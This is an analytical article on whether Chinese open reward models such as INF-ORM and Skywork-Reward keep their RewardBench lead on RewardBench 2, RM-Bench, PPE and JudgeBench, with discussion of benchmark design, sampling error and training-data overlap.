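# Whether Chinese open reward models keep their rank on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, PPE and JudgeBench

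## Reward models and the original RewardBench ranking

A reward model scores a language model's answer to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train the language model or to pick the best of several answers. Researchers compare reward models on benchmarks. The first widely used one was RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released in March 2024. From late 2024, openly released models from Chinese developers led its ranking.

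Those models can also be ranked on four newer or harder benchmarks: RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) and JudgeBench. Some leads held, some shrank and some reversed, depending on the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) lists scores on all four for 24 open reward models, alongside its own new V2 series. Among those 24, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B ranks first on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 ranks fourth on RewardBench, second on JudgeBench and seventeenth on RM-Bench.

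### From comparisons to a score

Most open reward models start out as ordinary language models. The developer copies a pretrained model (the backbone) and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The result is a scalar reward model, which the developer trains on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected).

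People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer on a scale, so the training has to get numbers out of comparisons. The usual tool is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, set it out, the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

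where $r$ is the reward model's score. Dividing through by the numerator shows that only the difference between the two scores matters. Training then minimises, averaged over all the pairs, the loss

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and grows roughly in step with the gap when the order is wrong.

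The model card for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, from the company INF, has an example that is easy to work through. Tom has 20 oranges, gives away 5, buys 3, and divides the rest equally among himself and four friends. One answer divides 18 by 5 and gets 3.6, which is right. The other forgets Tom, divides by 4 and gets 4.5. The reward model gives the first answer 4.97 and the second 2.89. The difference is 2.08, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a probability of about 89% that the first answer is better. If this were a training pair with the right answer labelled as chosen, the loss would be about 0.12. With the labels swapped it would be about 2.20, and the correction to the model would be eight times as strong. (INF trained with a variant that gives more weight to pairs with a clearer winner, so the 89% is an illustration rather than a calibrated estimate.)

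Reward model scores have no fixed scale, so a wider gap between two answers does not mean a better model. In *Label Distribution Learning for Reward Model*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues report that their model gave scores of 7.08 and −3.46 on a nearly identical puzzle about apples, a gap five times as wide. A benchmark that checks only which answer scores higher treats the two results as equal.

Once trained, a reward model has two main uses. The simpler one is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four answers score 1.2, 0.4, 2.9 and 2.7, the user gets the third. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way to use more computation when answering, without changing the language model's weights. If the third answer is fluent but wrong, the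 user still gets it, however well the reward model ranked the other three.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The language model in training, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity to maximise is

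$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, KL a measure of how far apart their outputs are, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty (0.05 in the main PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues). The penalty is there because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, including answers that the reward model overrates. An error that a fixed test set would never expose can become the policy's habit.

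### What the original RewardBench tests

RewardBench consists of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four sections.

| Section | Pairs | Chosen answer against rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A good reply against a clearly weaker one, from two chat evaluations (AlpacaEval and MT-Bench) |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A correct reply against one that looks good but misses the instruction, mostly from LLMBar, a set partly built to fool language-model judges |
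| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful reply; for harmless prompts with alarming words, a helpful reply against a refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code against buggy code in six programming languages (984 pairs); a human reference solution against a model's wrong one in mathematics (447 pairs) |

The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the pair right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing gives 50%. Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, all pairs count equally. In Reasoning, Ai2 gives the mathematics pairs extra weight so that mathematics and code each count for half of the section score. The overall score is the average of the section scores.

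Lambert and colleagues also included a fifth section of older preference test sets, at half weight. The leaderboard scores that developers quoted from October 2024 on match an unweighted average of the four sections in the table. The two scales give slightly different scores. For example, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the best model in the 2024 paper, scores 89.0 with the fifth section and 90.8 without it.

The sections count equally toward the overall score but differ greatly in size, so individual pairs carry very different weights. One pair in Chat moves the overall score by 0.07 points, one in Chat Hard by 0.05, one in Safety by 0.03, and one coding pair by just over 0.01. A reward model needs five or six more wins in code to gain as much as it would from one more win in Chat.

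In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a person wrote the right answer and a language model wrote the wrong one, so a reward model might score well by telling human from machine writing. Liu and colleagues note that Ai2 acknowledged possible spurious correlations in the reasoning data. When the leaderboard opened, nobody had shown that a higher score led to a better policy, and Lambert and colleagues called relating RewardBench scores to usefulness in training a crucial next step.

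### Which developers count as Chinese

Here, "Chinese" refers to where a reward model's developer is based, not to the origin of its backbone, which often differs. INF built INF-ORM on Llama 3.1 70B, from the American company Meta, and Skywork built its strongest 2024 models on Google's Gemma 2 27B, but all of these count as Chinese. Starling-RM-34B, which ranked first in Ai2's launch announcement, *RewardBench*, counts as American because a team at Berkeley developed it, although they fine-tuned it from Yi-Chat, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI.

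Skywork AI, which develops the Skywork-Reward models, belongs to Kunlun, an internet company in Beijing. INF is an AI company in Shanghai. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, develops the InternLM models, including InternLM2-Reward. The laboratory and its academic partners also developed POLAR, a reward model that compares an answer with a reference answer. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, by Chen and colleagues, appears to come from Lenovo, the computer maker. Its model card gives no affiliation, but the sample code on the card loads the model from a path with Lenovo's name.

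The high-ranking QRM-Gemma-2-27B counts as a Chinese model here only because it derives from Skywork's work. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka used Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 as its backbone and trained part of the network on Skywork's preference data.

### The leaders in early 2025

The lead changed hands a few times by small margins. On 1 October 2024, according to Nvidia's model card *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, the American chipmaker's model stood first with 94.1 and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B second with 93.8. By December, INF reported 95.1 for its own model, and a revised version of Skywork's had passed Nvidia's with 94.3. In early 2025 Chen and colleagues listed these as the top six:

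| Model | Backbone | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 96.6 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 99.1 | 95.1 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 27B | 96.4 | 90.8 | 93.8 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 92.7 | 98.3 | 94.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Gemma 2 27B | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 94.3 |
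| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Llama 3.1 70B | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 94.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 27B | 95.8 | 91.4 | 91.9 | 96.1 | 93.8 |

Half of the top twelve models on that list came from Chinese developers, and three more were Dorka's. General-purpose models did worse. Liu and colleagues report scores of 86.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 84.2 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both were used as generative judges, language models that write out a comparison or a grade instead of returning only a number.

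The gap between first and second place is about as large as the effect of a single Chat pair on the score. It is also smaller than the 0.2-point difference between Nemotron's score in the table above (94.1) and its score in the 24-model comparison (93.9). Such small discrepancies are hard to avoid. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* traces some of them to numerical quirks in models that use rotary position embeddings, the method Llama and many other models use to encode word order. Running the model at higher precision reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

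Sampling error is larger still. Treating the 2,985 pairs as a random sample of the pairs Ai2 might have collected gives a score near 95 a standard error of about half a point. Comparisons between models are more precise than that figure suggests because the models are scored on the same pairs, but these data still can't distinguish 95.1 from 95.0. The 0.8-point gap between INF-ORM and Skywork's v0.2 could reflect a real difference or sampling error.

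The Chinese models' lead over Nvidia also depends on one section, Chat Hard, where Nemotron scores about five points below INF-ORM. Nemotron has the best Chat and Safety scores of the six models, and the highest average across the three sections other than Chat Hard, at 96.9 against 96.4 for both INF-ORM and LDL. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, more than nine in ten of them from LLMBar. It may well deserve the most attention, because a good reward model should catch subtle failures to follow an instruction, but it is a narrow basis for claiming that one model is best.

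RewardBench leaves little room to distinguish models that score above 90. INF-ORM's section scores imply that it gets roughly 110 of the 2,985 pairs wrong. An unknown share of those may have doubtful labels, since, as Liu and colleagues point out, Ai2 validated the pairs by hand but gave no details of how. In the 24-model comparison, 14 models score above 90 on RewardBench, all within five points of one another. On RewardBench 2, the same 14 spread over twenty points, from 56.3 to 76.7, and over ten without the lowest-scoring model.

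By 2025, Liu and colleagues had found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably come with better scores elsewhere, and the reward-model researcher Zhilin Wang had treated the benchmark as saturated at 95.1 in the essay *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still calls RewardBench the most widely used reward model benchmark and reports scores on it, while noting its known biases.

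## How the four newer benchmarks score a reward model

The leading models on RewardBench score too close together to rank with confidence. RewardBench 2 is harder because it has more wrong answers per prompt, RM-Bench because it varies the style of the answers, and PPE and JudgeBench because they draw right and wrong answers from the same language model. A reward model can therefore lose rank on one of these benchmarks for reasons that don't apply to the others.

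### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people asked a chatbot. Ai2 took them, with the users' consent, from the project behind WildChat, a collection of chat logs. It then checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models. The Safety prompts come from an existing dataset, CoCoNot, and the researchers wrote the Ties prompts with some help from AI models.

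| Domain | Prompts | Right answer against wrong answers | How Ai2 settled the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate text against text with errors, often small ones | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Text that meets a constraint, such as an emoji after every sentence, against text that doesn't | A program checked the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Correct solution against incorrect ones | Majority vote, then a manual check |
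| Safety | 450 | Proper refusal against compliance | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answer to the question against answers to slightly different questions | By construction |
| Ties | 102 | Several equally good answers against wrong ones | Manual check |

In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model scores all four separately and earns the point only if the right answer scores highest. One Math prompt asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is an acute scalene triangle. All three wrong answers call it obtuse, two of them after stating that 80° is more than 90°. A reward model that scores the right answer above only two of these gets no point.

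When a model has to score the right answer above three wrong ones, random guessing gives 25% instead of 50%, and good models score lower too. A model that prefers the right answer to any single wrong one 90% of the time would win all three comparisons only 73% of the time if they were independent. They aren't independent, because a right answer that the model underrates tends to lose to several wrong ones at once, so the true figure would be between 73% and 90%. Leading RewardBench models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2, and some of that drop comes from the stricter scoring rule.

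The labels are weakest in Factuality. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. Ai2 discarded the roughly 30% of items where the two models disagreed, but labels that both models got wrong remain. Many of the wrong answers come from models that Ai2 had instructed to make subtle errors, which reward models catch more easily than natural mistakes.

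The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so prompts in small domains count for more, as on the first RewardBench. One Precise Instruction Following prompt moves the final score by 0.10 points, while one Focus prompt moves it by 0.03. The domains also differ a lot in difficulty. INF-ORM, for example, scores 96.4 on Safety and 41.9 on Precise Instruction Following.

Ties has its own scoring rule because its prompts have several right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a good reward model should rate them about equally and above every wrong answer. The Ties score combines two checks. The first is whether every right answer scores above every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one exceeds the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. Suppose a model gives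 red 5.0, green 4.6, violet 3.9 and brown 3.5. It passes the first check but fails the second, because red beats violet by 1.1 and violet beats brown by only 0.4. In reinforcement learning, this model would reward a policy more for switching from violet to red than for switching from brown to violet. The other benchmarks' headline scores depend only on the order of the answers' scores, not on the size of the gaps.

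### RM-Bench

Strong language models tend to write long, neatly formatted answers, so a reward model can do well on many tests just by preferring that style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to separate this preference from the ability to judge content. Its 1,327 prompts (129 in chat, 441 in safety, 529 in mathematics and 228 in code) come from older test sets, largely the ones that Ai2 had used for RewardBench.

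GPT-4o generated nearly all the answers in RM-Bench, both right and wrong, but a Llama model without safety training generated the harmful replies. For chat, the team got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers to each prompt and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Three right answers and three wrong ones make nine comparisons per prompt:

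| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer long | Wrong answer long, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right answer long** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right answer long, formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

In RM-Bench's easy comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style. In the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Liu, Yao and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, scored by an open reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B. A short answer that correctly says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition gets 4.48. The same text with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" gets 4.47. Adding a clause to that wrong answer raises its score to 4.66, so the model ranks it above the correct one.

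RM-Bench's overall score is the average of easy, normal and hard accuracy, with the four domains counting equally. A model that scored answers only on how elaborate they are would get 100 on easy, 50 on normal and 0 on hard, for an average of 50, the same as guessing.

Very different models can get nearly the same overall score. In the original results, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model from Upstage, averages 64.8, and the reward model BTRM_Qwen2_7b averages 64.9. SOLAR scores 57.5 on easy and 69.4 on hard, so it does better when the wrong answer is the longer one. BTRM scores 90.7 on easy and 34.5 on hard. This difference matters to a developer who worries that a policy will learn to pad its answers.

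Code accuracy, which makes up a quarter of the score, also separates models poorly. Among the twenty best models in the original results, it ranges only from 49.6 to 59.4, and guessing would score 50.

### PPE

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, built two separately scored tests to predict how good a language model would become after training with a given reward model, without running the training each time. They describe the tests in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

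The preference test uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover more than 121 languages, with a little over half of the prompts in English. The reward model is right if it gives the higher score to the answer the user preferred. Frick and colleagues leave out ties when they compute accuracy.

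No reward model could score 100 on this test, because two users can vote in opposite ways on the same pair. Nobody checks whether the preferred reply is correct. If users like long replies with bullet points, a model that also favors them scores higher here and lower on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench.

The correctness test uses five older benchmarks whose answers a program can check: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (Python programming) and IFEval (following exact instructions). For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 answers. The team then dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, leaving 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers.

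Suppose 12 of the 32 programs for a programming task pass the tests. For the accuracy score, Frick and colleagues draw five pairs, each with one working and one broken program, and count how often the reward model scores the working one higher. They also measure best-of-N directly. They take random samples of every size from 1 to 32 programs and plot how often the program with the highest reward score works. Picking at random would succeed 37.5% of the time at every sample size. A useful reward model's curve rises, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a working program. But a larger sample is also more likely to contain a broken program that the reward model overrates, and on MBPP-Plus the curves of many reward models eventually turn down.

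Length is a poor predictor of the better answer in this test. The NaiveVerbosityModel baseline, which presumably just picks the longer answer, scores 46% on average and 31% on MBPP-Plus.

To find out which of their measures predicted the quality of trained models, Frick and colleagues at Berkeley trained copies of one language model with different reward models and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the resulting policies. The other teams that compared their scores with trained policies used automatic tests, and Liu, Yao and colleagues compared only four reward models. The Berkeley trial is therefore the most direct evidence of how well benchmark scores predict users' preferences. In that trial, the RewardBench scores of top models correlated negatively with the quality of the policies they trained.

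### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) designed *JudgeBench* for generative judges, but it works equally well for scalar reward models. It has 350 pairs of answers: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, the reasoning and mathematics questions from LiveBench, and the coding tasks from LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming contests.

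JudgeBench is based on the idea that a model which can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. The team had GPT-4o answer each question several times, discarded the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each of the rest. For instance, GPT-4o might choose option C for a college physics question in one attempt and option F in another, with equally confident reasoning. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style gives little indication of which is correct. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the labels so that a correct answer in an unusual format wouldn't count as wrong.

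JudgeBench scores generative judges and scalar reward models differently. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so Tan and colleagues ask each judge twice, with the order swapped, and mark contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge guessing at random each time would score 25%. A random scalar reward model would score 50%, because it scores each answer separately and order doesn't matter. A reward model that scores 62 therefore may not be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than GPT-4o, which scores 59.8 as a judge. GPT-4o is also at a disadvantage because the pairs come from questions it found hard.

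### Old prompts, new prompts and what counts as right

| Test | Where the prompts come from | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly unseen questions from real users | Correctness, following the instruction, proper refusal |
| RM-Bench | Older test sets, largely shared with RewardBench | Correctness and safety, regardless of style |
| PPE preference | Chatbot Arena conversations | One user's vote |
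| PPE correctness | Five older benchmarks | A program's check |
| JudgeBench | Three older benchmarks | A program's check, confirmed by a language model |

Reusing prompts risks contamination. A backbone pretrained on the MATH problems may recognise the right result even if it can't assess the reasoning. But the answers in all these tests are new, so a reward model can't have memorised the pairs unless they later leaked into training data. Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect new Chatbot Arena votes at any time, which would address leakage in the preference test.

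If a reward model had gained its RewardBench score by learning that benchmark's prompts, RM-Bench might not expose it, because so many of the prompts are the same. RewardBench 2 is better placed to do so. On the other hand, RewardBench 2 comes from the same laboratory as RewardBench and has similar domains, so a model built for that mix of chat, safety and mathematics should feel at home there. (PPE and JudgeBench have no safety section at all.)

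### The 24-model comparison

Liu and colleagues at Skywork scored 24 open models on all of these tests, not counting Skywork's own V2 series. The models range from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. This 24-model comparison is the most complete one available, but Skywork compiled it for a paper that presents its own models, and some of the numbers are unreliable.

The RewardBench 2 column looks sound. All seven of the 24 models that also appear in Ai2's list of top scorers have identical scores in both. The RM-Bench column is another matter, because two versions of the Skywork paper disagree:

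| Model | Earlier version | Rank | Current version | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 73.8 | 1 | 75.4 | 1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 72.1 | 5 | 64.7 | 24 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 70.0 | 12 | 67.6 | 17 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68.3 | 18 | 72.1 | 5 |

One of Skywork's models falls from fifth to last, and InternLM2-20B rises from eighteenth to fifth. Sampling error can't explain these changes because the benchmark is the same.

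The small Skywork model's drop in score may be an error. The current version lists it at 70.5 on easy, 74.2 on normal and 49.3 on hard. A model that scores this low on hard, where the wrong answer looks better, should score very high on easy, where the right answer looks better, but this one is listed as scoring lower on easy than on normal. An easy score of 92.8, which would be typical, would give exactly the old average of 72.1.

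The most likely explanation for the change in InternLM2-20B's score is that Skywork first copied a score and later ran the model itself. The earlier 68.3 is the score Liu, Yao and colleagues reported in the original RM-Bench paper. Skywork's current scores for InternLM2-20B and nine other models are 1.7 to 4.5 points higher than that paper's. InternLM2-7B, the only other model in both tables, has 67.1 in each. If Skywork copied that score too, the 7B model's rank is too low.

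A smaller discrepancy affects PPE correctness. Frick and colleagues' results for the first Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B average about 57%, while Skywork reports 60.1%. Five other models have nearly the same scores in both sources. With the lower figure, the model would rank about twenty-first instead of sixteenth.

The top model among these 24 also isn't necessarily the best overall. INF-ORM leads them on PPE correctness with 64.4, but Skywork's table leaves out Athene-RM-70B, an open reward model from the American company Nexusflow, which had already scored 69 in Frick and colleagues' own results.

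### How much of a rank is noise

Sampling error affects the newer tests as it does RewardBench. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent items right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 65% on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 points, or 2.9 in Skywork's table, which weights the four categories equally. For a model that scores 63% on PPE's 16,038 preference votes, it is 0.4 points, or closer to 0.5 if a third of the votes were ties.

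Estimates for the other tests are rougher because a model that misjudges one comparison for a prompt will often misjudge the rest. RM-Bench has nine comparisons per prompt, and PPE correctness has five pairs. The lower figures below treat all comparisons as independent, and the higher ones treat each prompt as a single item.

| Test | Standard error of one score, in points | A group that is hard to separate in the 24-model comparison |
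|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 2.5 to 2.9 | 14 models, from fifth to eighteenth place, within 2.3 points |
| RewardBench 2 | about 1.1 | 5 models, from first to fifth place, within 1.4 points |
| RM-Bench | 0.5 to 1.4 | 7 models, from second to eighth place, within 1.5 points |
| PPE correctness | 0.4 to 1.0 | 10 models, from ninth to eighteenth place, within 1.1 points |
| PPE preference | 0.4 to 0.5 | 3 models, from third to fifth place, within 0.5 points |

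On JudgeBench, about eight pairs out of 350, or 2.3 points, separate fifth place from eighteenth, so a thirteen-place drop could be due to chance. On PPE preference, a 2.3-point gap would be three or four times the standard error of the difference between two models, and very unlikely to be due to chance.

The standard error of the difference between two scores is larger than that of a single score, because both scores are uncertain. If two models took separate tests of JudgeBench's size, it would be about 3.6 points, and only a gap of about seven points would be convincing. INF-ORM leads second-placed Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 by 3.7 points (70.2 against 66.5), well short of that.

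In fact the models answer the same items, which helps. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements matter. If the first model alone is right on a share $b$ of the items and the second alone on a share $c$, the gap is $b - c$ and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Two unrelated models with INF-ORM's and Skywork's scores would disagree on about 43% of the pairs. Models that share training data or a backbone should disagree less often. If these two disagreed on 20%, the standard error of the 3.7-point lead would be 2.4 points, and the lead would still be inconclusive. If they disagreed on 10%, the standard error would be 1.7 points, and the lead would probably be real. Finding out how often they disagreed requires each model's result on every pair, which the published totals don't give.

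Noise also tends to lower the rank of top models on the next test. The model that comes first among several near-equals has usually had some luck, which doesn't carry over. The top three on RewardBench in early 2025 were within 0.7 points of one another, so at least one or two of them should slip on a new benchmark even if nobody had fitted anything to the old one. Chance alone would often produce a fall from first to third or fourth. A fall from fourth to seventeenth, like that of Skywork's 27B model on RM-Bench, is harder to explain by luck, although with the earlier version's score it would have been a fall to twelfth.

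## Skywork's 2024 reward models and the models built on them

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 matters more than its fourth place on RewardBench suggests, because several of its closest rivals started from the same model or the same training data. In the 24-model comparison it stays in the top eight on every benchmark except RM-Bench:

| Benchmark | Score | Rank | Points behind first place |
|---|---|---|---|
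| RewardBench | 94.3 | 4 | 0.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.3 | 5 | 1.4 |
| PPE preference | 63.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| PPE correctness | 61.9 | 8 | 2.5 |
| RM-Bench | 67.6 | 17 | 7.8 |
| JudgeBench | 66.5 | 2 | 3.7 |

Most of these gaps are small. On JudgeBench, about eight pairs separate its second place from fifth. The 7.8-point gap on RM-Bench is several times the standard error, although it was 3.8 points in the earlier version of Skywork's table.

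### The training data

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes a standard training recipe and an unusually small dataset. Other developers often trained reward models on several hundred thousand preference pairs or more. Skywork pooled about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets and kept 81,973, which it rounds to 80,000. It trained Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B for two passes over these pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

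| Source | Pairs kept | Who wrote the answers | Who chose the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | Llama 3 and 3.1 models | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People |

The Magpie datasets contain no human writing. A chat model, given only the marker that opens a user's turn, wrote a plausible question and then five answers to it. ArmoRM scored the answers, and the highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected ones. So for nearly three quarters of the pairs, Skywork's models learned to reproduce the judgments of ArmoRM, the reward model that led RewardBench in the original 2024 paper. People labelled only 17% of the pairs.

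Magpie made up about 93% of the original pool, and Skywork cut it more heavily than any other source. Skywork ranked the Magpie pairs by the average ArmoRM score of their two answers, then kept the top 30% in mathematics, the top 30% in code and the top 10% of everything else. ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from the 70-billion versions. Skywork attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted a little from the smaller model's scores, which left only 42 of that model's pairs. Nearly two thirds of the Magpie pairs that Skywork kept concern mathematics or code.

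Skywork kept only the WildGuardMix safety pairs that had adversarial prompts and that an earlier version of its reward model already got right. Training on the whole adversarial set had reduced general ability more than it improved safety.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the data selection by training the same Gemma backbone on three datasets and evaluating each resulting model on RewardBench. One of these datasets, Preference 700K, is an older public mixture of about 700,000 pairs.

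| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 | 88.1 |
| Skywork's full pool, 378,000 pairs | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
| Skywork's selection, 80,000 pairs | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of sources, and the filtering added 1.2 points. Chat Hard accounts for almost 90% of the total gain over Preference 700K. The OffsetBias pairs probably helped there, since their rejected answers, much like those in Chat Hard, look well made but contain specific errors.

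Skywork also compared eight loss functions, again on RewardBench. Bradley-Terry came first with 93.8, but five others scored between 92.9 and 93.7, and with one run each, their order means little. Because Skywork judged its design choices on RewardBench, these experiments don't show whether the choices helped on other benchmarks.

### What the overlap with RewardBench was worth

While Skywork was writing its paper, Ai2 warned it that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra, the part of Magpie generated by Llama 3.1 405B, might overlap with RewardBench. Ai2 suspected that Meta had trained Llama on the RewardBench prompts, in which case the model could have reproduced them when generating user questions.

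Ai2's script flags a training prompt if it shares a run of at least seven words with a RewardBench prompt. It flagged 5,402 prompts in Skywork's original data. Skywork removed the flagged pairs in Magpie Ultra, which left 445 flagged prompts. Skywork then retrained both models on the remaining 77,000 or so pairs and released them as v0.2.

Some overlap remained, as 460 RewardBench prompts still had at least one match, down from 673. But Liu and colleagues also trained on a version without any flagged pairs and got almost identical scores.

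This contamination was mild. The overlapping pairs repeated RewardBench's questions, or phrases from them, but had their own answers, labeled by ArmoRM. A reward model could not have learned from them which of RewardBench's two answers was the chosen one. Many matches may also be stock phrases, since unrelated programming tasks can easily share seven words in a row.

If the overlap had inflated the original scores, the RewardBench results should have dropped in v0.2. They rose slightly:

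| Benchmark | 27B, v0.1 | 27B, v0.2 | 8B, v0.1 | 8B, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.8 | 94.3 | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.8 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| PPE preference | 60.3 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| PPE correctness | 60.1 | 61.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| RM-Bench | 68.5 | 67.6 | 71.8 | 64.7 (doubtful) |
| JudgeBench | 65.2 | 66.5 | 62.0 | 62.9 |

The gains on RewardBench are about as large as the standard error, so any benefit from the overlap is too small to detect in these scores. Skywork trained each version only once. For v0.2, it changed both the data and the training procedure, using a small validation set to decide when to stop.

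Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs had labels that conflicted with RewardBench's preferences, but they did not check this. If they are right, removing RewardBench's prompts from the training data also brought the remaining labels closer to RewardBench's preferences.

The one large drop in the table is the 8B v0.2 model's RM-Bench score, which was already doubtful because its easy accuracy (70.5) is implausibly low. In the RM-Bench paper, Liu, Yao and colleagues reported scores for v0.1 of 89.0 on easy, 74.7 on normal and 46.6 on hard. The v0.2 scores on normal and hard are nearly the same, and removing 6% of the training data is unlikely to have lowered only the easy score by 18 points. With v0.1's easy score, v0.2 would average 70.8 and rank tenth instead of last.

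Skywork had higher-scoring models that it held back for further testing. After manual inspection and more filtering with language models, it cut the dataset to 66,000 pairs, and the 27B model reached 96.3 on RewardBench. Adding 20,000 pairs that it had earlier discarded raised the score to 96.8, above the 95.1 that later put INF-ORM in first place. Liu and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the higher scores came from overfitting or a better reward signal.

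### The fall on RM-Bench

On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer, the 27B v0.2 model is right only 42.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues report the following scores in the V2 paper:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 72.2 |
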